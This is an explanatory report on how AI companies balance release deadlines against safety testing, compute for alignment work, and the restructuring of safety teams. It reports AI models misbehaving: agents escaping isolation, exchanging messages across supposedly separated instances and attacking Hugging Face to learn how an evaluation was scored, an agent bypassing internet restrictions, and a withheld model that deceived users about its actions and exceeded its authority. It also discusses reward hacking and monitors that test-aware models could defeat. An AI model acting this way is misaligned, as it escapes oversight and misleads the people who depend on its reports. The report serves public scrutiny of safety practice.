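In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons. By the following spring, its leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o. Three people, speaking anonymously because they feared retaliation, told The Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to meet that date by rushing through a new set of tests for catastrophic harm. The Post's July 2024 article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, also reported that OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun.

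OpenAI's safety tests of GPT-4o took one week. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that the timing was "squeezed", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

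OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* helps explain how both sides could believe what they said. It describes more than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, who attacked successive versions of the model from early March until late June 2024. They had been testing GPT-4o for about two months when it launched, and they continued after the public had access. The single week applied to a separate set of tests, under the Preparedness Framework, for the most severe dangers. OpenAI therefore tested GPT-4o for more than a week overall, but the general testing doesn't address the objection that the tests for catastrophic risks needed more time.

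OpenAI's staff did run the new tests, and nothing in the Post's account suggests that they found a danger and hid it. The complaint is about how thoroughly they could test. An invitation to a launch party doesn't prove that leaders had already decided to release the model, since companies plan launches in advance. But a tester who has received one knows that her colleagues expect the model to pass by the launch date.

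### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave its testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds, from the same report, that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the change "reckless". Some researchers also said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons.

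OpenAI responded that it had automated more of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, said automation had let the company strike "a good balance". OpenAI also updates its models more often now, frequently without retraining them from scratch. A small update may not need as much review as GPT-4 did, so comparing six months with six days can exaggerate the decline.

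Heidecke's argument works better for some tests than for others. A computer can give a model a thousand multiple-choice questions at once and mark the answers within an hour, so allowing a month would add little. Other tests are slow by nature. GPT-6 Astra's attack on a real browser took 41 hours, so three such trials, one after another, would take more than five days, not counting time to read the results or repeat a trial. Studies with human volunteers or laboratory equipment take longer still. Automation therefore answers the tester's complaint only if OpenAI keeps enough time for the tests it cannot automate, and nobody outside the company can check that from the number of days alone.

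### Late paperwork at Google and automated review at Meta

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that this apparently broke promises Google had made to the United States government and at international summits. Google published the card about three weeks later. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

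A missing model card doesn't prove that the tests were missing. Google had labelled the first version of the model experimental, and its staff may have had every result on the day of the launch. But because Google published the card late, outsiders couldn't check the testing in the weeks when people were deciding whether to use the model. A few months later, Google was more cautious and waited to release a stronger version called Deep Think, a mode in which the model weighs several hypotheses before it answers. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a product announcement from the same year, says the company was taking extra time over Deep Think's safety evaluations and asking safety experts for more advice. In neither case did outsiders know what Google's reviewers had recommended.

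Managers at Meta faced the same choice between speed and scrutiny, though their case concerns features of Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook more than frontier models. For years, human reviewers had assessed almost every new feature for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false content. In May 2025 the broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to hand most of this work to AI (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*). The plan covered 90 per cent of risk assessments, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

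A former Meta executive thought that the change would create higher risks. Another person NPR interviewed was more sympathetic, because people can only review so much in a given time, but she wanted humans to check the systems. Meta replied that it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme and was refining its processes to identify risks better and decide faster. It can't drop the privacy reviews altogether, because an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has required them since 2012. Under that agreement, Meta evidently still has a good deal of room to decide whether people or automated systems do the reviews.

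### The Hugging Face attack and the gap it exposed

These disputes are all about what a company must do before it releases a product to the public. But the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 began in a test inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the cause. OpenAI staff were evaluating how well the models could attack computer systems, and had reduced the safeguards to see the models' full ability. The models then got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

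METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. This differs slightly from early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. In both accounts, the agents were targeting the test itself by means that nobody had allowed.

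Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, confirmed at a conference in August that staff had learned of the escape only from Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported his talk, adds that this was the models' second escape. According to its technical report, OpenAI established on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had only just released, according to Fortune. Sol had therefore already passed the company's release review, but that review covered the version customers would use, with its refusals and monitors in place. In the test, OpenAI ran the model with weaker safeguards and in a different environment, so the risks were different and the release review didn't show that the test was safe.

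OpenAI's rules did cover development, but mostly for models that it had already judged Critical. This creates a problem of order. To learn whether a model is Critical at hacking, testers have to let it hack as well as it can, which means weakening the safeguards. The most dangerous experiment then comes before the label that would have required the strongest protection. Fortune's experts argued that the models behind the attack might already have been Critical, in which case OpenAI's own policy should have made it pause their development. (Astra, the model that OpenAI did later declare Critical, took no part in the attack.)

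A second weakness was how OpenAI had sorted the dangers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed hacking among the abilities that carry firm duties. It listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards only as "research categories", for which the company was still working out tests. At Hugging Face the agents combined all three abilities, but the last two had no threshold that could have triggered any duties.

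Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations in three cases, all because of the same misconfigured test environment at Irregular, the security company that also tested OpenAI's Astra. Irregular told the Inquirer that it had fixed the problem and was developing standards for safer tests. In the same weeks, Meta said that one of its newly released models had got into someone else's computer system, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*. Using outside testers is usually a good idea, but it adds another place from which a model can escape.

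### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research computing clusters. It then built a more restricted setup and let projects resume one by one. On 7 August, when it announced that Astra might be Critical, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer to do this safely" but "hopefully not too long".

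The larger interruption was to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results. OpenAI halted this training for two weeks for the models it meant to release. It kept its biggest planned run on hold for longer while staff did smaller runs to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that an automated system now checks the models' activity and passes anything suspicious to other programs for investigation. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity.

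An hour is much better than a week, but only if the system notices something. The checks add about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models need, and OpenAI said that the security work as a whole had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Its willingness to accept them suggests that it wanted more than good publicity.

However, the delay to the product was short. The biggest run resumed on 28 August, and the launch of Astra began on 3 September, less than four weeks after Altman had asked for a little longer. No one has published a launch date planned before the attack, so outsiders can't say whether the review delayed Astra by a month or hardly at all. Most of what they know about the extent of the pause also comes from OpenAI.

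The launch soon led to a complaint much like the one against Google. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models. It argued that this may have broken California's SB 53, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had published a long system card at the launch, so the dispute is about whether that card covered everything the company had promised. The complaint is a watchdog's accusation, not a finding by the Attorney General. But after July, the public had more reason to want OpenAI's full reasoning on loss of control than on any other risk.

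### The model that OpenAI did not release

The August repairs did not close every gap. In September, an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models in response. It has since cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as an argument for common rules, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

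Days later OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI treated this decision as separate from the training pause, since GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had stopped.

Researchers had raised the concerns during internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse about exceeding its authority, continuing without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the interview at length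 and credits OpenAI for both the decision and its announcement.

Of the public cases, this one comes closest to what a review is for. Staff found a fault before the launch, and leadership gave up the launch because of it. The decision came at a commercially awkward time, when Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's view, had a clear lead among the strongest models with its new Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI also acted on a fault that its main thresholds would not necessarily have caught, since neither deception nor overreach is one of the three dangerous abilities in its framework.

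There are reasons not to read too much into this decision. The original Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship to sell. It also hoped to train the same underlying model further, so it had not lost the most expensive part of the work. Altman told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that lies about what it has done and takes actions nobody wanted is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. A model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted would be a harder test of the review.

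### Anthropic's pauses

At the end of August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted its external cyber evaluations. As at OpenAI, these measures came after its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents, the Greek site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The statement, as relayed, gives no other reason for the delay. The motive may have been caution, which would make this a rare example of a company slowing down before something had gone wrong, but a company can also put off training because its chips or data aren't ready.

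Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Its conduct since then shows that a company can stop without having promised to. But because Anthropic had dropped the promise, nobody could have held it to account if it had carried on.

### Safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a safety check that would take place before release. Staff would write a safety case, like those Google DeepMind uses for releases, to show that a large training run is safe enough to continue. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of the argument: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

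The part on alignment would have to show that the training doesn't teach bad habits. Models in reinforcement learning often find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Rewarding these shortcuts teaches the model to take more of them. OpenAI therefore wants people and AI agents to clean up the training tasks, and wants the grading software to penalise attempts to cheat. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level above which work stops. The grading software should not be given the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded or penalised for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing.

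OpenAI would test containment by having partly trained versions of the model try to break out of the test environment, so that engineers can repair the weak points. It also wants live monitoring that can call a member of staff and automatically pause a run before harm occurs. It would store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would help any later investigation.

OpenAI acknowledged that its September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside the company or by customers. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. By 18 November, OpenAI was reporting that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training,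 and that this was slowing its releases. It also said that, for the time being, the responsible way to train frontier models was without any live internet connection.

OpenAI expects several layers of protection to catch what any one of them misses. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. If each of three layers fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together only once in a thousand. But if there is also a 5 per cent chance that the model has learned to recognise tests and conceal its intentions, and this would defeat all three layers, the chance of complete failure rises about fiftyfold, to roughly 5 per cent. Astra's ability to control its written reasoning makes such a shared weakness more than a theoretical worry, and a good safety case would have to address it directly.

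Safety cases also just move the time pressure to an earlier stage, when thousands of expensive processors may sit idle while someone finishes the argument. The person who judges the argument still works for the company paying for those processors. Safety cases do improve the record, though. If staff have to write down why a run may continue, someone can later compare their reasons with what happened, which was much harder to do for GPT-4o or the test in India.

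### Why these cases do not add up to a rate

The public cases can't show how often safety review gives way to a deadline, because rushed reviews and halted releases become known in different ways. Most of what the public knows about rushed reviews comes from employees who talked to reporters, or from a lawsuit that forced a former executive to testify. The public learns about halted releases mainly from company announcements.

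A company might make 30 release decisions, rush the safety review in 12 of them and halt 3 releases for safety. If a quarter of the rushed reviews leak and the company announces every halt, the public hears of three rushed reviews and three halts. It would conclude that the two are equally common, although rushing was four times as common. The public can also underestimate how careful a company is. If a company quietly postpones ten models whose launch dates it had never announced, newspapers won't report the delays because nobody outside the company could see them.

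Company announcements and leaks also change over time. OpenAI and Anthropic had more reason to publicise their caution after the break-ins of 2026 than before, so the cluster of pauses that autumn may partly reflect a new habit of announcing them. Leaks depend on people willing to take a risk, and may become rarer now that OpenAI has dismissed safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). OpenAI also appears in far more of these stories than Microsoft or xAI, perhaps because its reviews are weaker, or perhaps just because it has more former employees and more reporters covering it.

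The cases are still good evidence that a deadline can shrink a review, that companies have published safety reports late, and that a company can stop a launch when it wants to. To measure how often review holds when a release is urgent, somebody would need the full list of a company's release decisions, with the planned date, the days allowed for testing, the reviewers' advice and the outcome. Companies could compile this list from their records, and an auditor could check it without publishing details that would help an attacker.

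## How much staff and computing power does safety work get?

Safety staff need computing power for long-term research as well as for tests before a launch. The best-documented dispute over resources concerns research into controlling models far more capable than today's. In July 2023 OpenAI promised this research a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Less than a year later the company closed the team leading the work, and people who knew the team said it had never received anything close to that share.

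Computing power, or compute, here means time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Research and product teams compete for the same chips, so how a company divides them shows a good deal about its priorities.

### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment is the work of making an AI system do what people intend. The usual methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI argued that people could not reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. It warned that such systems could lead to human extinction, and gave itself four years to solve the problem of aligning them.

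The plan required a lot of computing power because the team wanted to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then run it at vast scale to do further alignment work. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people check other AI systems, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the models. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them.

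Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and Leike said that 20 per cent of compute "is not a small amount".

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The amount was based on what the company had secured by then. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, so its readers could easily have understood it as a fifth of everything OpenAI would acquire by 2027. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem as a whole rather than to the Superalignment team alone. It called that team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many others to contribute, so it could count their compute toward the pledge too.

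### What 20 per cent is worth after four years

AI companies keep buying chips, so a fixed amount of compute soon becomes a small share of the total. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of yearly capacity in 2023 and gave alignment research 20 units every year. If total capacity tripled annually, alignment research's share would fall from 20% in 2023 to about 2% in 2025. This growth rate is hypothetical.

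| Year | Total capacity | Safety share at 20 units a year | Safety share at 5 units a year | Units needed to keep a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 20 |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 60 |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 180 |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 540 |
| 2027 | 8,100 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 1,620 |

If the researchers keep getting 20 units a year, their share still falls below 1 per cent in 2026 and to a quarter of 1 per cent in 2027. Even if capacity only doubled each year, their share in 2027 would be 1.25 per cent.

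The figures for 5 units a year are based on a narrower reading, in which OpenAI owed 20 units in total over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes one person familiar with the team's work as saying that OpenAI never made clear how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The last schedule makes some sense, because the plan needed the most compute once the automated researcher existed.

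In the example, OpenAI has 4,000 units in total from 2023 to 2026. Alignment research gets 20 of them on the narrowest reading, 80 if it receives 20 a year, and 800 if it receives a fifth of the total. The word "secured" is also ambiguous. OpenAI may have included chips that it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger than the table shows.

### The refused requests

Kahn spoke to about six people who knew the team's work, and all said it never received close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets. The sources said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.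 McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model succeeded in controlling a stronger one, a small-scale version of people controlling a system smarter than themselves. But one source said the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the fight over Altman didn't cause it, and ordinary competition for chips is a more likely explanation.

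According to Tech Brew, Farrow and Marantz later reported in The New Yorker that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware. This agrees with Kahn's account, although both reports rely heavily on insiders and may share some sources.

OpenAI may not have broken its promise on some readings. The team existed for less than one of the four years, and a company that planned to provide most of the compute in 2027 would have provided little by May 2024. The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the missing percentage, because a company that meant to spend a fifth of its 2023 compute on this problem had no obvious reason to keep rejecting small requests from the team it had called its main bet. If OpenAI could give the team 1 per cent and still claim to be on schedule, the promise was too vague for anyone to rely on.

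### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

Sutskever and Leike both left in the same week of May 2024. Leike explained his decision in a series of posts, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also thought the team had too little say over the company's work, and disagreements about this had brought him to a "breaking point", Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. Leike ended by appealing to his remaining colleagues to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024).

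OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. According to Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, OpenAI described the change as merging them into its wider research instead of keeping them separate. Later closures at OpenAI again raise the question of whether such mergers help or harm safety.

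Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a public reply. They wrote that the company had to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, and put much more weight on studying the models OpenAI was building than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

This is a serious position, since researchers can learn things from a real model that they could not have worked out in advance. But it doesn't answer the complaint about compute, because testing current models also takes chips, and the Superalignment team had planned to run many of its experiments on current models.

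By August 2024, OpenAI had lost nearly half of its staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person), according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). After leaving OpenAI, Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised a reported $8 billion (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, 2026).

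### The figures since then

Recent figures cover particular teams, grants and tasks. The Chinese technology writer 苗正 (2026) reports in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* that OpenAI's Mission Alignment team had six members when the company broke it up in February 2026. That figure is not a count of everyone at OpenAI who worked on safety.

The largest recent move of staff was at Anthropic, which says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. That is six times as many people as OpenAI's Superalignment team had when it ended, but they do different jobs. Security engineers may stop someone from stealing a model, or stop the model from escaping. Reliability engineers mostly keep a service running, and privacy engineers protect customers' data. Many of the 150 may therefore be doing useful work that has little to do with catastrophic risk. The move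 does show that Anthropic was willing to give up a good deal of product development, at least for a while.

Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring has needed extra compute equal to 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. This is separate from the 2023 pledge. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that it is not 20 per cent of the company's chips, budget or researchers, and that the share varies with the type of work. If monitored models use 30 of a company's 100 units of compute, monitoring adds 6 units, or just under 6 per cent of the new total. OpenAI requires monitoring during reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, when testing those models with tools, and whenever anyone runs Astra.

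OpenAI has also told the Los Angeles Times and others that it is "investing significantly more" so that it can step in faster when a model misbehaves, but it did not give an amount.

The companies also pay for some outside research. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund set up by the British government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI argued that independent researchers can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and said the money would not affect which projects the fund chose, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Microsoft also contributed to the fund, which reached £27 million and supported 60 projects in eight countries in its first round, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard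 AI development*.

The fund matters to academics, since a typical grant is between £50,000 and £1 million, but it costs OpenAI very little. The company's annualized revenue was $24 billion at the end of 2025, according to people cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). At that rate, it took in $7.5 million in less than three hours.

In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged a much larger sum, $1 billion in grants over a year, so that AI would benefit "all of humanity". WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the money is for health research and for dealing with AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health. These may be excellent causes, but the pledge shouldn't be mistaken for safety spending, because little of this work would help anyone find out whether a new model deceives its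 testers.

Outside evaluators add some staff. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years. METR's team at Anthropic is the same size.

None of these figures is a company's total, and none covers Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so they can't show which of the six companies does the most safety work.

### What counts as safety work

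Even complete figures would be hard to compare, because companies can define "safety" differently. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees. Thirty do alignment research, 40 test models for dangerous abilities, 90 work on preventing misuse and on content policy (the rules for what a model may produce), and 140 protect the company's computers and data. The company could truthfully say that 3, 7, 16 or 30 per cent of its staff work on safety. A rival of the same size with twice as many alignment researchers would report only 6 per cent if it counted nobody else, and could look less committed than a company reporting 30 per cent.

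OpenAI has grouped its safety work in different ways. In 2023 it counted Superalignment separately from its work on misuse, bias and disinformation. In November 2026 it listed alignment as one layer of protection, alongside monitoring and isolation from the internet. After the Hugging Face incident, isolating models is clearly safety work, but a few years ago a company might have counted much of that work in its ordinary security budget.

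A reorganisation can also change the number of safety teams without changing how many people do safety work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team and moved senior members to other teams, where they would handle cyber and biological threats. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told ETV Bharat that its research leaders in these areas all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

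A harder problem is that some safety research also improves the product. Training a model on human feedback is a standard alignment method, and it also makes a chatbot helpful and polite enough to sell. Similarly, 苗正 notes that a model may score better on a safety benchmark because it is more capable in general. Sutskever's new company is an extreme case because it intends to advance AI's capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. Its $8 billion could count entirely as safety spending or mostly as an investment in more powerful AI.

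One way to define safety work more narrowly is to ask whether a company would do it if it cared only about customers and revenue. Such a company would still fix a model that annoyed people with false answers. It would have less reason to use a month of compute to check whether the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest nobody is watching, particularly if the most likely result is a delayed launch. This test doesn't settle every case, but it identifies the work most likely to lose out when teams compete for chips.

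### Should safety have a fixed share?

The Superalignment team's experience is a good argument for guaranteeing safety teams a share of a lab's computing power. A team that must request compute every quarter has to make its case repeatedly, often against colleagues who can promise revenue within months. That case is hard to make in a budget request because the benefit of safety research is usually an accident that doesn't happen. Funding can then depend on having a powerful patron, and Kahn's sources thought the Superalignment team had lost its only one. With a guaranteed share, researchers could plan year-long experiments and hire people who would otherwise doubt that they'd get the chips.

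Competition strengthens the case for safety quotas but makes it harder for a single company to adopt one. 苗正 describes research from the University of Chicago that models AI development as a race in which companies put resources into speed before safety. In such a race, a company that reserved a fifth of its chips for safety research would fall behind rivals that didn't, unless that research also improved its models. As with safeguards, a common rule for all companies would reduce this disadvantage.

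The main argument against quotas is that the right amount changes. A young field may be short of good ideas, and giving 25 people a fifth of a large company's chips could leave many of the chips idle. Later, when the researchers want to test a promising method on the largest models, a fifth may be too little. A fixed share of staff has the same problem. 苗正 reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that the company now trains models much faster and releases them more often, which makes coordinating safety work harder than ever. A team of 50 that handles ten releases a year instead of five has half as much time for each, even if its share of the staff hasn't changed.

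A company could also meet a quota by relabelling existing work as safety work. If OpenAI had to devote 20 per cent of its compute to safety, it could count model monitoring, security tests and the training that makes its products follow instructions. It might comply without running any new alignment experiments. Managers who had met the target could then treat it as a ceiling and refuse further requests for safety compute.

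These objections are strong against a single number for everything a company calls safety, but weaker against a modest minimum for a narrow category. A company could reserve, say, 5 per cent of its current compute for alignment research and dangerous-capability tests, and let other teams borrow what the researchers don't need. Because the minimum would be a share of current compute, it would grow with the company, unlike a fixed amount based on the chips of 2023. The right percentage is debatable, but whatever it is, the company should also record every request it refuses and send that record to its board. With such a record, OpenAI's directors would have seen in early 2024 that the company was refusing requests from its Superalignment team, months before both of the team's leaders resigned.

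## What changes when a safety team is dissolved or merged?

When an AI company dissolves a safety team, the members usually move to other groups in the company. They get new managers, and their old duties may be split among people who also have other work. It can take months to tell whether the company now does less for safety, and outsiders seldom see the staffing figures and test plans that would show this.

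After OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, it broke up two smaller teams and put its main safety organisation under its research leadership. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies. Google, Microsoft and Meta made similar changes a few years earlier.

| Team | Task | Dates | Reason the company gave | Where people and duties went |
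|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Ethical AI | Research on AI's harms to society | Lost both leaders between December 2020 and February 2021 | To bring its responsible-AI groups together | The team continued under a new head of responsible AI |
| Microsoft: ethics and society | Building ethical principles into products | Closed in March 2023 | Company-wide layoffs | Most staff had moved elsewhere in 2022; the last seven or so lost their jobs |
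| Meta: Responsible AI | Checking AI products for bias and other harms | 2019 to November 2023 | To bring staff closer to product development | Mostly to the generative AI group |
| OpenAI: AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Closed in October 2024 | None on record; its head had resigned | To other parts of the company |
| OpenAI: Mission Alignment | Promoting the aim that AGI should benefit everyone | September 2024 to early 2026 | Routine reorganisation | To other teams; its head became chief futurist |
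| OpenAI: Safety Systems | Alignment, safeguards and tests for dangerous abilities | Moved under research in July 2026 | Earlier influence on models and launches | Same field of work, under a vice president for research and safety |
| OpenAI: Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | Set up in 2023; closure in July 2026 disputed | Deeper integration with research | Separate leads for each risk, all under the head of safety |

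### Two closures and a merger at OpenAI

Closing a safety team can lead employees to leave who might otherwise have stayed. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of AGI Readiness, announced his resignation in October 2024, and the company broke up his team. Business Insider reported that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. He also warned that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, according to the newsletter Obsolete. A colleague who had worked closely with him soon left too, telling staff that it seemed possible to do more from outside now that Brundage and the team were gone.

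OpenAI's Mission Alignment team began on 25 September 2024, when Sam Altman announced that Joshua Achiam would lead it. OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams early in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. (Another report counts six, which may leave out Achiam.) The team promoted the company's stated purpose, although Gizmodo treats it as the apparent successor to Superalignment, which did technical research on controlling very capable models. Its closure is therefore weaker evidence than Superalignment's about whether anyone tests new models properly. Achiam stayed on as chief futurist for about five months, then left after nine years at OpenAI.

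The merger of July 2026 affected work much closer to model releases. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had overseen alignment work and tests for dangerous abilities. When he left, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who already led alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, quotes Chen as saying that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

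According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. If the first change had brought safety and research close together, it isn't obvious why OpenAI needed another, though the faster pace of releases that Chen described could be the reason.

Wired published its report on 10 July, about a day before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. A new reporting line can't cause a security failure that quickly. A reorganisation already under way could have distracted the people who should have noticed the danger, but there is no public evidence that it did.

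### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

MIT professor Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The company also called the changes streamlining ahead of its initial public offering of shares.

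In its denial, OpenAI pointed to its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologises for repeating the original claim and says that, as it understands it, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin (2026) added OpenAI's denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

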